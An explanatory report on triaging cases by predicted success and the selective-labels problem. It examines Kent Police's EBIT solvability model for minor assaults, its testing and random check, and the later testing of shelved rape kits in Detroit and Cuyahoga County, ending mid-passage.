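# AI triage by predicted success, and the cases nobody attempts

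## How triage by predicted success works, and why its mistakes go unseen

Triage by predicted success means ranking cases by the estimated chance that work on them will succeed, and dropping those below a threshold. A case can be a crime report, a patient, a grant proposal or a practice problem for an AI system. The most promising cases come first, rather than the most urgent as in ordinary hospital triage. Organisations with more cases than their staff can handle have always done some of this by intuition, and increasingly they leave the ranking to a statistical model.

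The practice is used in four sectors. Police forces use it to decide which crimes get a detective. Kent Police in England, for example, close assault cases that a model rates as unlikely to be solved. In medicine, doctors and transplant services consider a patient's predicted survival before they commit an operation, an organ or an intensive-care bed. Research funders, employers and companies that pay outsiders for reports of software flaws use it to choose which submissions an expert will read. In AI development, engineers use it to select the problems a model trains on, and AI agents have begun to use it to choose their own tasks.

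Some of the most useful evidence comes from places that didn't use AI. Researchers there could find out what happened to the dropped cases because somebody reopened them years later or a neighbouring institution attempted similar ones. AI deployments seldom produce this kind of evidence.

To triage by predicted success, an organisation gathers records of its past cases, each showing what staff knew at the start and whether the work succeeded. It fits a model to these records, which can be anything from a points table to a large neural network, and uses it to estimate each new case's probability of success. Managers then set a threshold according to capacity. If staff can handle 300 of the next 1,000 cases, managers set the threshold to let 300 through. The cases above it, the attempted cases, get the full investigation, treatment, review or other effort. Staff or software close the rest,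 the dropped cases, without that work. When work on the attempted cases ends, the organisation adds their outcomes to the records it will use to build its next model.

### A worked example

There is good reason to work this way, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive and 100 of them are winnable, meaning they would succeed if attempted. Staff have time for 300. If they choose at random, they win about 30 cases, compared with 80 if they follow a good model's ranking.

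That is 50 more solved crimes or surviving patients for the same money. Dropping 700 cases is not in itself an objection to the model, since any other way of choosing would also drop 700. Random choice would drop about 70 winnable cases, while the model drops 20. The other 680 cases the model drops would have failed anyway, and working on them would have taken hours that the winnable cases needed.

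Three figures describe how the triage went, and they give very different impressions of it.

| Figure | Formula | In the example | Can the organisation compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among attempted cases | successes ÷ attempts | 80 ÷ 300 = 27% | Yes |
| False omission rate | winnable cases dropped ÷ all cases dropped | 20 ÷ 700 = 2.9% | No |
| Miss rate | winnable cases dropped ÷ all winnable cases | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | No |

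A manager who somehow learned the false omission rate could truthfully report that 97% of the dropped cases were hopeless, even though the organisation had lost a fifth of the cases it could have won. The 20 winnable cases it dropped are only 3% of all dropped cases but 20% of all winnable ones, because far more cases were dropped than were winnable. When most cases are hopeless, the false omission rate will look negligible almost regardless of what the model does.

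In practice the manager learns neither figure. At the end of the year, the file contains 300 attempts and 80 successes. It would contain the same numbers if 200 of the 1,000 cases had been winnable and the model had dropped 120 of them, a miss rate of 60%. Judging by the file alone, anywhere from none to all of the 700 dropped cases could have been winnable, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 90%.

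When triage gets stricter, the success rate among attempted cases, which is the one figure the organisation can compute, improves even as the miss rate worsens. If the staff take only the 100 top-ranked cases and win 45, the success rate rises from 27% to 45%, but the miss rate rises from 20% to 55%. Anyone whose pay or reputation depends on the success rate therefore has a reason to attempt fewer cases. This is one route to goal displacement, a shift of effort from the original purpose to whatever raises the measured figure.

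### Selective labels

A case's label is its recorded outcome, and data have selective labels when outcomes exist only for the cases somebody chose to attempt. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail, and the court finds out whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. In triage terms, release is the attempt and a return to court is the success, so a jailed defendant who would have come back is a case that would have succeeded if the judge had attempted it.

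Such data can show whether a model is right to reject a case that people accepted, but not whether it is right to accept one that they rejected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no such record for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved. That missing evidence is what matters for triage, because a wrongly dropped case comes to light only if someone more generous takes it on.

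More data of the same kind do not fix this. The organisation wants to know P(success | features), the chance of success for a case with given features, but a model trained on its records can estimate only P(success | features, attempted), the chance among cases that were attempted. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, note that as the number of cases grows without limit, the error rate measured on labelled cases approaches the true error rate for attempted cases, which in general differs from the error rate for all cases.

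The two probabilities differ for a couple of reasons. One is that people who choose cases often see things that never reach the database. For example, detectives might take on a burglary without camera footage only when the victim sounds sure of a name. The recorded success rate for burglaries without footage will then be decent, and a model will predict the same rate for those where the victim has no idea who did it. If the detectives had instead picked the hardest cases, the model would underestimate success. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same mechanism in the prediction of heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Which patients get a confirming test depends on the heart trace and also on clinical information outside it, so the patients with known outcomes are a skewed sample even among people whose traces look alike.

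The other reason is that staff may never attempt some kinds of case. The standard correction for a skewed sample weights each observed case by one divided by its chance of selection. If staff attempt 5% of cases of a certain kind, each attempted case counts as twenty. If they never attempt that kind, there are no cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is normal under selective labels, and give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model can only extrapolate to such groups from other groups.

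Human choosers disagree with one another and are inconsistent, so they let through a few unpromising cases, while a model with a fixed threshold lets through none. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the resulting loop. The decision-maker publishes a model, the model scores each new case, and the decision-maker observes an outcome only if the score reaches the threshold. Retraining on the accepted cases alone, which the paper calls the naive solution, leaves everything below the threshold out of the next model too. Full automation removes the problem of hidden information, since the system's owner knows every input it used, but it also means that no outcomes are observed below the threshold.

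One response is to fill in the missing outcomes with a guess. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this with data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have data on whether the child went into out-of-home care within two years. Where past decisions implied less than a 5% chance of an investigation, the researchers assumed the workers were right and recorded the outcome as "no placement". This barely changed measured performance on the real data, probably because workers screened out few calls with that much confidence. On partly simulated data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that workers had confidently and rightly screened out, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

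The method is reasonable for its purpose, but it assumes that experts are right when they consistently drop a kind of case. Anyone trying to find out how many dropped cases were winnable would need to test that assumption. A model's predictions also depend on how the missing outcomes are filled in. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways of doing this and found that switching between them changed the predictions more than switching to a different type of model did.

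In medicine, a misleading outcome can take the place of the missing one. If doctors withdraw treatment after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and the death is recorded as if it confirmed the prediction. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because it led people not to try. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts what would have happened to such patients with continued treatment, and scores the model on them separately. The experts' answers are clinically informed, but they come from the same profession whose pessimism is under examination.

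### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

The direct remedy is a random check: staff attempt a random sample of the cases that triage would drop. Where nobody has run one, researchers look for something close to it in old records. In many organisations, several people decide on similar cases, and the lenient ones attempt more of them than the strict ones. If cases reach these people more or less by chance, a case that a strict person dropped could as easily have gone to a lenient one, so the lenient person's results help show what the strict one missed.

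Lakkaraju and colleagues built a test on this, which they call contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge released 90 defendants out of 100, and a stricter judge released 70 out of a comparable 100. The test removes the defendants a model ranks as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90 until 70 remain. The outcomes of all 70 are known, so one can count how many failed to return and compare that with the strict judge's count. This compares the model and the judge fairly without guesses about jailed defendants, but it leaves out the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

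Chen and colleagues derive limits on what such comparisons can reveal about a miss rate, and their formula is easy to apply by hand. The share of winnable cases is at least the highest share that any decision-maker won. To find the upper limit, add the share each decision-maker won to the share they never attempted, since every unattempted case might have been winnable, and take the lowest total.

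In another invented example, 10% of cases are again winnable. A strict officer attempts 30% of incoming cases and wins 8% of all incoming cases. A colleague attempts 60% and wins 9%. These figures put the winnable share between 9% and 49% (the colleague's 9% plus the 40% the colleague never attempted), so the strict officer's miss rate is between 11% and 84%. If a third officer attempts 95% and wins 9.8%, the range for the winnable share narrows to 9.8% to 14.8%, and the range for the strict officer's miss rate narrows to 18% to 46%. The true miss rate is 20%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the third officer attempting almost every case.

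Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because defendants come to this judge at random, the rate of misconduct among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge sits in New York City, so they extrapolate from the real judges with high release rates. A risk model that they built with this correction, and with a further adjustment to remove racial disparities, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional model's. This is decent evidence that selective labels make ordinary models less accurate and that researchers can correct some of the error. But bail is a favourable setting, because the law directs judges to release most defendants and researchers therefore don't have to extrapolate far. In an organisation that drops 70% of its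 cases, there may be nobody who attempts close to all of them.

The method rests on several assumptions, which Chen and colleagues state formally. Decision-makers must differ in how readily they attempt a case. Cases must be assigned to them at random, or as good as random after accounting for recorded features. Every kind of case must have some chance of being attempted. And the decision-maker's identity must affect the recorded outcome only through the choice to attempt or drop the case. Even when all these assumptions hold, the method gives only a range. Getting a single number requires restricting how unrecorded information influences the decisions, the outcomes or both, and Chen and colleagues think that restriction is often implausible in practice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between accuracy and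 fairness, also gets only partial answers when the human decision-maker sees information that is missing from the data.

Comparing a lenient decision-maker with a strict one shows what the strict one missed only if they differ in strictness alone. In that case, the lenient one attempts everything the strict one would and more, so any extra successes are the strict one's misses. But in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) found that radiologists who look for pneumonia also differ in skill. Less skilled radiologists, anxious about missing a sick patient, diagnose more people, yet Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* reports that they also miss more cases. The study covered more than four million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed ones, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute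 where two of the study's three authors are senior fellows. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons between decision-makers can be highly misleading if they ignore differences in skill.

Automation removes the differences in leniency that all of these comparisons rely on. When one model with one threshold replaces forty officers, every case is held to the same standard, unless the threshold happens to vary between offices or from month to month.

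### Winnable with how much effort?

So far, this report has treated "winnable" as a fixed property of a case. That is roughly right for bail, since release is much the same whichever judge orders it. D'Amour notes that the usual mathematics builds in this assumption by allowing a case's outcome to depend on the decision it received, but not on how anyone reached that decision or on what happened to other cases.

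Triage strains both conditions. An attempt at solving an assault can mean two phone calls or six weeks of work, and a lenient officer who spreads the same hours over more cases gives each of them less. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist for every individual, even when hidden, and outcomes that exist only if the individual is accepted. A single dropped case can involve both kinds. The fingerprint on the window either matches one in the database or doesn't, even if no one checks, but whether the neighbour would have talked depends on who asks and how often.

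The number of winnable cases depends on how much work each one gets. Suppose the 100 winnable cases in the first example are those that ten hours of work would win, and that thirty hours each would win 150, including 50 in the dropped pile. The same triage then misses 20% of winnable cases by the ten-hour standard and 33% by the thirty-hour standard. However, 3,000 hours are enough for 300 attempts at ten hours each, but only 100 at thirty. Case files also don't usually record how much work was done. A case that failed after two phone calls is recorded like any other failure, and the next model learns from it that similar cases are not worth attempting.

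## Kent Police: closing assaults that a model calls unlikely to be solved

In January 2018 Kent Police, a large county force in south-east England, began using a model to help decide which minor assaults to keep investigating. The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) covers common assault and low-level public order offences, such as threatening or abusive behaviour. Staff apply it after an officer has made the first enquiries. Demand for these investigations was growing, as recorded violence and public order offences in England and Wales had doubled in five years, mainly because the recording rules had changed. The number that ended in a charge or caution had barely moved.

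*The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) explains how the tool works and how it performed. McFadzien worked at the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, which builds such tools for police forces, and the other three authors were Kent officers, including the chief constable. In EBIT's predictions, success means a "detection", the police term for a case that ends in a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution (an informal settlement with the offender).

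### Eight questions and a threshold

The team built the model from 482 detected and 522 undetected cases from 2016. For each case, they recorded only what an officer would have known at the end of the preliminary investigation. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights of the factors present and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They kept eight factors in the final model.

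| Factor | Weight | Multiplies the odds of detection by |
|---|---|---|
| Named suspect | 3.464 | 32 |
| Victim supports prosecution | 2.387 | 10.9 |
| Forensic evidence | 1.904 | 6.7 |
| Reported within 28 days | 1.606 | 5.0 |
| Police evidence | 1.413 | 4.1 |
| CCTV evidence | 0.676 | 2.0 |
| Linked to other cases | 0.629 | 1.9 |
| Cooperative witness | 0.380 | 1.5 |

The total starts at −6.758, and adding the weights gives L. The score is 1/(1 + e^−L), and the software sends a case for investigation if the score reaches 0.5.

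A promptly reported assault with no other factor scores 0.01. With a named suspect and a victim who supports prosecution, it scores 0.67 and is passed on for investigation. With a supportive victim, a cooperative witness and CCTV, but no named suspect, it scores 0.15. A case with a named suspect but a victim who doesn't want to prosecute scores 0.16. So a case usually needs both a named suspect and a supportive victim to be investigated.

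Once corrected for the makeup of the training sample, a score of 0.5 means about a one-in-eight chance of detection, and 0.67 means a little over one in five. Nearly half of the cases in the sample were detections, compared with about 12% of such offences in Kent that year (2,804 detected and 21,210 undetected). A detected case was therefore about seven times as likely as an undetected one to enter the sample. The published formula doesn't correct for this, so EBIT was more lenient than its threshold suggests.

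The team left out two factors that helped predict detection, because using them would have damaged the tool's legitimacy. One was whether the victim had been drinking, which roughly halved the odds of detection, and the other was who had reported the crime. McFadzien and colleagues call it "highly unpalatable" to treat drunk victims differently from sober ones. A victim's drinking can still affect the prediction, since a drunk victim may be less able to name the attacker, and a name carries the largest weight in the model. A drunk suspect raised the odds of detection, with stronger statistical support than either of the two omitted factors, but the final model leaves this out too, for no stated reason.

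EBIT excludes domestic abuse, hate crime and any assault serious enough for a charge above common assault. For cases that score below 0.5, staff answer further public-interest questions in the software. These include whether the victim is a repeat victim or entitled to enhanced support, whether the suspect was in a position of trust, and whether a named suspect has a criminal history, is on bail or is out of prison on licence. For some questions, a single yes triggers a review by a supervisor, while others need two positive answers. The supervisor can order an investigation, refer the victim to another service or close the case. If nothing triggers a review, the software recommends closing the case until further evidence turns up. The staff who answer the questions never see the score.

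### "Only 3% false negatives"

The team tested the model on a fresh random sample of 931 cases from 2016. The model allocated 289 for investigation, of which 113 (39%) had been detected. Of the 642 it would have dropped, 26 had been detected. McFadzien and colleagues summarise this as "only 3% false negatives".

The percentage depends on what one divides the 26 by:

- 26 ÷ 931 = 2.8% of all cases, the published figure;
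- 26 ÷ 642 = 4.0% of dropped cases, the false omission rate;
- 26 ÷ 139 = 18.7% of the cases that Kent had detected (113 + 26), the miss rate.

Kent would have lost nearly a fifth of its detections. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 26%.

The paper uses the stricter denominator elsewhere. Its false-positive rate of 22% is 176 wrongly allocated cases divided by the 792 undetected ones, rather than by all 931. Its false-negative rate of 13% for the training sample is 63 missed detections out of 482. The same method would give a false-negative rate of 19% for the test sample.

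This is still a strong result for the model. If Kent had picked 289 of the 931 cases at random, it would have kept about 43 detections instead of 113. A force unwilling to lose 19% of its detections can lower the threshold and investigate more cases. McFadzien and colleagues plot this trade-off so managers can choose.

A less obvious problem is that the test counts a case as solvable only if Kent solved it in 2016. According to *PEEL: Police effectiveness, efficiency and legitimacy 2018/19*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, Kent closed 25,963 investigations in the year to March 2017, 23.4% of all its crimes, because a victim did not support action against an identified suspect. Officers told the inspectors that they were very likely to close a case if the victim was not fully engaged, and the inspectors found that this sometimes happened before anyone had contacted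 the suspect.

If officers gave up early on the same kinds of case in the 2016 sample, part of the large weight on victim support reflects those decisions. Testing the model against the same records can't detect this, so the 19% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

### From 39% in testing to 5% in use

In the first six months of 2018, staff put 7,947 cases through EBIT. The model allocated 3,427 of them (43%), and 175 of those were detected, a success rate of 5.1% compared with 39% in testing. The test rate would have given about 1,340 detections, and even the 2016 rate of 12%, with no selection, would have given about 400.

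The ranking still worked. The quarter of allocated cases with the highest scores had 2.7 times the detection rate of the lowest quarter, and more than 10% of cases scoring above 0.9 were detected. But the overall detection rate had fallen. McFadzien and colleagues report the 5% rate without explaining the fall, and no explanation appears to be documented elsewhere, though several are possible.

One is better crime recording, which HMICFRS found was partly why recorded crime in Kent rose by 34.7% in the year to March 2018. Many of the extra offences may have been minor incidents with little evidence. But if detections had stayed the same while cases grew by a third, a 12% detection rate would have fallen only to about 9%.

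Another possible explanation is that the easiest cases no longer reached the tool. *Solving burglary offences* (Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee, 2019) excluded crimes solved during the initial investigation, because a decision about further work had not solved them. McFadzien and colleagues do not list such cases among their exclusions. If the 2016 sample contained assaults where officers had arrested someone on the spot, the model got credit in testing for predicting the outcome of cases that were already solved. Once the tool was live, staff would have had no reason to put those cases through it.

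The volumes are consistent with this. Kent had about 24,000 of these offences in 2016, or 12,000 in half a year. Recorded crime was rising, yet only 7,947 cases went through EBIT in six months. Olphin and colleagues also cite RAND research from the 1970s in which about 22% of solved cases involved an arrest at the scene, and in another 44% the offender was identified when the crime was reported.

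The answers to the eight questions may also have differed between the training data and live use. Experienced detectives extracted many of the factors in the training data from case files, whereas control-room staff answered on-screen prompts in live use. If the staff were quicker to record that a victim supported prosecution, more cases would have passed the threshold on weaker grounds, which would fit the rise in the share allocated from 31% to 43%. Victims could also have changed their minds later. HMICFRS reported that some officers had excessive workloads, so an allocated case did not necessarily get much work.

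The early loss of easy cases seems the most likely main cause, but this is a guess. Kent Police could have tested it by counting how many of the 139 detections in the test sample came from arrests at the scene.

Ordinary records from live use are also a poor guide to the solvable cases that EBIT misses. Of the 4,520 cases it did not allocate, a small number were detected anyway. Most of these had been reopened because new evidence came to light, often CCTV or a suspect's name, and a small minority because of the public-interest questions. Cases reopened this way provide little information about the thousands in which nobody looked for such evidence.

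### The random check

Kent then investigated cases that its own model would have dropped, which few organisations do. McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, describe the experiment as the first published study of its kind. Officers fully investigated 788 randomly selected cases, whatever EBIT recommended. EBIT would have allocated 360 of them and dropped 428. Officers detected 19 of the 360 and 3 of the 428.

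| | Test sample from 2016 | Live use, early 2018 | Random check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 931 | 7,947 | 788 |
| Allocated by EBIT | 289 (31%) | 3,427 (43%) | 360 (46%) |
| Detected among these | 113 (39%) | 175 (5.1%) | 19 (5.3%) |
| Detected among the rest | 26 of 642 (4.0%) | a few, mostly reopened | 3 of 428 (0.7%) |
| Miss rate | 19% | unknown | 14% |

The force investigated cases on both sides of the threshold, so it has outcomes for both and can fill the gap in the middle column. Because it chose the 428 low-scoring cases at random, they should resemble the other cases that EBIT drops.

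The estimates are rough because they rest on only three missed detections. The false omission rate of 0.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2%, so at least 98% of the dropped cases probably could not have been solved with the work they got. The miss rate of 14% has an interval of about 3% to 35%, so Kent may have been losing anywhere from very few of its solvable cases to about a third of them.

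McFadzien and Sherman describe the result as an improvement in accuracy over the original tests three years earlier. The false omission rate fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the share of all cases detected also fell, from 15% to 3%. With about a fifth as many solvable cases overall, we would expect about a fifth as many among the dropped cases even if the model had not improved. The miss rate, which doesn't fall just because fewer cases are solvable, went from 19% to 14%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

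The experiment makes a good case for triage. The force investigated 143 cases with low EBIT scores for each detection, compared with 19 cases with high scores. If the 0.7% detection rate for low-scoring cases also applied to the 4,520 cases not allocated in early 2018, investigating them all would have produced about 32 more detections, though the interval runs from 6 to 93. The cases Kent did investigate in that period produced 175 detections.

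McFadzien and Sherman propose random checks as a permanent "maintenance pathway" to keep testing whether it is safe to close the cases EBIT rejects. At the 2018 volume, checking one dropped case in ten would add about 900 investigations a year to the existing total of nearly 7,000, and might lead to six detections. The extra work would be a real burden for a busy force, and measuring the miss rate precisely would take years. A smaller check would still reveal a sharp rise in the false omission rate, for instance after a change in the type of crime reported.

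If investigators in such a check know which cases the tool marked for closure, they may put less work into them and so confirm the prediction. A random check also shows only what the usual amount of work would have solved, not whether more effort would have solved more cases.

### The argument over closing cases early

McFadzien and colleagues defend EBIT mainly on grounds of harm. Minor assaults and public order offences are numerous but account for a very small share of the harm that crime does to a community. They are also expensive to pursue, since the victim and suspect have usually met face to face and solving the case often requires an arrest and interviews. Officers who spend time on cases they are unlikely to solve have less time for knife crime and gangs.

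This is a reasonable argument, but the paper doesn't show that the time went there. To measure how much wasted police effort the model saved, it counts cases rather than hours. It also doesn't report whether Kent solved more serious violence afterwards.

The other main defence is that every eligible case gets the same questions and the same threshold, so whether a victim gets an investigation no longer depends on which officer or part of the county handles the report. McFadzien and colleagues also stress that the tool is an aid to experienced staff, not a replacement for them. But with the same threshold for every case, there are no lenient and strict officers to compare, which makes the random check more important.

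HMICFRS described EBIT in its 2018/19 report without criticising it, and rated Kent good at investigating crime. But the report criticised the force's habit of not pursuing cases effectively when the victim doesn't support the investigation, which EBIT's weights could reinforce. The inspectors told Kent to change this, warning that it could damage public confidence, and noted that better body-worn cameras were making it easier to prosecute without the victim's help. EBIT gives a promptly reported assault with a named suspect and an unwilling victim a score of 0.16, and its formula doesn't change as the cameras improve. Police evidence from a camera raises that score to 0.43, which is still below the threshold.

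Independence is another concern. The 2020 results came from the people who built EBIT and the force that used it, and Kent Police also helped fund the 2021 study. To their credit, they published the disappointing 5% and the counts needed to recalculate the 3%. No outside team appears to have repeated either study.

### Solvability scoring in 2025 and 2026

Police forces in England and Wales face more pressure to justify closing cases than they did when EBIT began. The share of crimes with a positive outcome, in which a suspect faces some form of justice, fell from 25% to 11% in the decade to 2024 (Dodd, *Police too overworked to investigate crime properly, report finds*, 2025). Dodd was reporting on HMICFRS's *An inspection into how effectively the police investigate crime* (2025), which made 11 recommendations on high-volume crime. By September 2026, the inspectorate had assessed 13 forces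 under a new inspection regime and rated none of them good at investigating crime (Police Professional, *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations*, 2026).

Kent's record has improved. KentOnline reported that an earlier inspection had found the number of crimes the force solved "unacceptably low". HMICFRS (2026) found that 12.4% of outcomes for crimes with a direct victim were positive in the year to June 2025, slightly above the median force's 12.2%. This figure is harder to inflate than a success rate among attempted cases, because its denominator includes crimes that the force closes early. Kent charged a smaller share of cases than the median force (8.2% against 9.1%) and made up the difference with community resolutions.

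The inspectors also reviewed individual files and judged that Kent had taken every investigative opportunity in 69 of 84 cases, and had supervised the closing of cases effectively in 49 of 73. In 24 cases the force had recorded the wrong outcome, and it had closed nine of those with enquiries still outstanding. The chapter on investigations doesn't mention EBIT, so it doesn't show whether the tool contributed to these failings or whether Kent still uses it.

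For fraud, Kent relies on a triage team that reviews every case. HMICFRS found that the team sometimes allocated cases it should have closed. It also found that Kent assigned fraud cases according to how the allegation had arrived, without considering their complexity.

Solvability screening for burglary is decades older than EBIT, and its accuracy figures raise the same problem. Olphin and colleagues describe a 1979 American test of a points-based screen that predicted the outcome correctly in 85% of cases and wrongly filed 6%. They note that some forces solve as few as 10.7% of burglaries. If such a force wrongly filed 6% of all its burglaries, it would lose more than half of those it could solve. For their own model, they used 9,655 burglaries from one British force and started with 253 variables, many of which they coded by hand from officers' notes.

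EBIT has spread beyond Kent. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists triage algorithms for Kent, West Yorkshire, Avon and Somerset, and Dyfed-Powys in Wales. Other forces also consider solvability, though not necessarily with a statistical model. South Yorkshire Police, for example, allocate crimes by the victim's vulnerability, the case's complexity and solvability factors, and a desk-based team can close a case without sending it to an investigator.

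Dyfed-Powys is the best-documented recent adopter. The *Specification Schedule* for the software, from the Dyfed-Powys Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, lists the same eight factors as Kent's model. It specifies a tool that indicates whether to investigate or "finalise without investigation", and that investigators and supervisors must be able to override. *Police and Crime Commissioner for Dyfed-Powys response to: HMICFRS Report*, the Commissioner's 2025 reply to the inspectorate's national report, states that the force had recently introduced the tool, which it calls e-Bit, for common assault and public order offences, and meant to extend it to more types of crime.

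Dyfed-Powys also planned to assess solvability earlier, starting in January 2026. While the caller was still on the phone, a central team would assess each crime that needed no immediate police visit and tell the caller if there would be no investigation. This would spare victims a long wait for bad news. But Kent fitted its model to what officers knew after a preliminary investigation. During a first call, police may not yet have looked for CCTV or spoken to a witness, and an unchecked factor could count as absent. If Dyfed-Powys uses e-Bit at that point, Kent's error rates can't be used to predict how accurate the tool will be.

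The old weights may also be out of date because of face-matching technology. On the 2016 records, CCTV without a name added little to a case's score, but a database match can now supply the name. The inspectorate told forces to search any image of a suspect against the Police National Database before closing an investigation. In Dyfed-Powys in 2025, an investigator had to email the intelligence bureau to request these searches, and a case closed during the first call has no investigator to do that. The force had suggested a system for searching 50 unidentified images at a time, which could solve this problem.

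In its national report, the inspectorate also told chief constables to monitor the share of crimes they allocate for investigation and to make sure each decision not to allocate is appropriate. The Commissioner replied that e-Bit is fully auditable and records every assessment. An audit can establish whether staff answered the questions correctly and followed the tool's advice. To learn how many of the closed assaults an investigation would have solved, Dyfed-Powys would have to investigate a random sample of them, as Kent did. Neither the specification nor the Commissioner's response provides for that.

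## Shelved crimes that were later investigated: rape kits and shootings

Detroit and Cuyahoga County, Ohio, reopened thousands of rape cases that detectives, not AI, had dropped. The results show what investigators can find in dropped cases, and they cover far more cases than the 428 low-scoring assaults in Kent's random check. A study of shootings in Boston measured how many more cases detectives solve when they put in more work, which Kent's check could not measure.

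### Why police left the kits untested

A rape kit, or sexual assault kit, holds the swabs and other samples that a nurse or doctor collects from a victim's body after an assault. Police are responsible for sending it to a laboratory. If the laboratory finds a usable DNA profile, it can enter the profile in CODIS, the US national DNA database, which compares it with profiles from known offenders and other crime scenes. Campbell, Pierce and colleagues (2016), in *Should Rape Kit Testing Be Prioritized by Victim–Offender Relationship?*, cite research suggesting that US police may hold more than 200,000 untested kits.

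In August 2009, a prosecutor touring a police storage building in Detroit asked about some boxes on the shelves and learned that they were rape kits. Campbell, Fehler-Cabral and colleagues (2015), in *The Detroit Sexual Assault Kit (SAK) Action Research Project (ARP)*, counted 11,219 kits and found that police had never sent 8,717 of them to a laboratory. To learn why, the researchers interviewed staff and read 1,268 police reports. Officers said they had judged the case first and then decided about the kit on that basis. One said that "a kit wouldn't be tested if there was no case to make". In effect, officers were using intuition to triage cases by predicted success.

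Officers had to ration their time. The sex crimes unit had twice lost half its staff, and the police laboratory typically had two or three DNA scientists. But the researchers found no statistical link between the staffing cuts and the share of kits that police submitted, and they attributed much of the problem to officers not believing victims. Detectives often assumed that a victim was a sex worker in a dispute over payment, or a teenager inventing an excuse for coming home late. When a 14-year-old reported that two men had abducted and raped her, the officer wrote that her account was false before giving any details of the assault. Police officials who read a draft of the study strongly disputed its material on the role of gender, race and class.

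*Investigative Outcomes of CODIS Matches in Previously Untested Sexual Assault Kits* (Davis, Jurek and colleagues, 2021) reviews other research that found police also saw no benefit in testing a kit when the suspect had already accepted a plea deal or said the victim had consented.

Some of the pessimism in Detroit was self-fulfilling. Officers described making one phone call or leaving a card at the door, then recording a victim who didn't reply as uncooperative. Others admitted to treating victims coldly to discourage them. Investigators from the prosecutor's office later traced 31 victims whose kits had produced matches, an average of nine years after the assault, and 57% chose to take part in a prosecution. A review team had picked these cases, so the percentage may not apply to the whole backlog. The result is still a reason for caution about models such as Kent's EBIT, which treat a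 victim's support for prosecution as a fact about the case, when it can depend on how the police behaved.

### What testing found

Detroit could not at first afford to test everything, so Campbell and colleagues drew random samples totalling 1,595 kits. Laboratories obtained 785 profiles good enough for the database, and 455 of these (28.5% of the kits tested) matched a known offender or DNA from another crime. In 127 cases, the match linked the attacker to another sexual assault. The city has since tested all 11,341 kits in the final count, and Fox 2 Detroit's *Wayne County says 830 serial rapists found in 11,000 rape kits* reports that about 5,000 of them matched no offender.

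Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, had a higher match rate. Lovell and Flannery followed 4,966 kits in *Describing and Quantifying How Previously Unsubmitted SAKs Advance from Testing to Disposition* (2017) and found matches for 1,935 (39%). More than a quarter of the defendants were linked to more than one victim. By February 2019, the county's task force had found 472 men whose DNA was in more than one kit, according to a Cleveland newspaper's figures reposted in IAPE's *Cuyahoga County Sexual Assault Kit Task Force nears indictment* (2019).

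Dropping a serial offender's case can therefore do more harm than the loss of one conviction. In July 2026, a Detroit jury found one man guilty of four sexual assaults committed between 1997 and 2004. According to the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office's *Detroit Man Sentenced in 4 Sexual Assaults Spanning from 1997 to 2004* (2026), all four kits had gone to the police and sat untested. Prompt testing might not have stopped him, since Detroit's laboratory didn't have full access to the national database until 2006. But even an accurate count of solved cases would leave out the later victims of an offender the police failed to catch.

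### Should the promising kits go first?

Many practitioners wanted to test kits from assaults by strangers first. When the victim knows the attacker, the police already have a name, so a DNA match seems to add little. Campbell's team compared the two kinds of kit, using Detroit cases still within the time limit for prosecution.

| | Attacker a stranger | Attacker known to the victim |
|---|---|---|
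| Kits tested | 445 | 449 |
| Profile entered in the database | 239 (54%) | 180 (40%) |
| Match | 156 (35%) | 103 (23%) |
| Match to another sexual assault | 51 (11%) | 18 (4%) |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that stranger and non-stranger kits are equally likely to produce a match and that stranger kits should not have priority. Their statistical models, which allow for how they drew the samples, found no significant difference in match rates, although stranger kits produced significantly more links to other sexual assaults. However, the raw match rates were 35% and 23%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. Some of the gap might be due to a different laboratory testing each group, though state police scientists checked that the laboratories' procedures were equivalent. In Cuyahoga County, Lovell and Flannery found that stranger and non-stranger kits produced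 matches about equally often.

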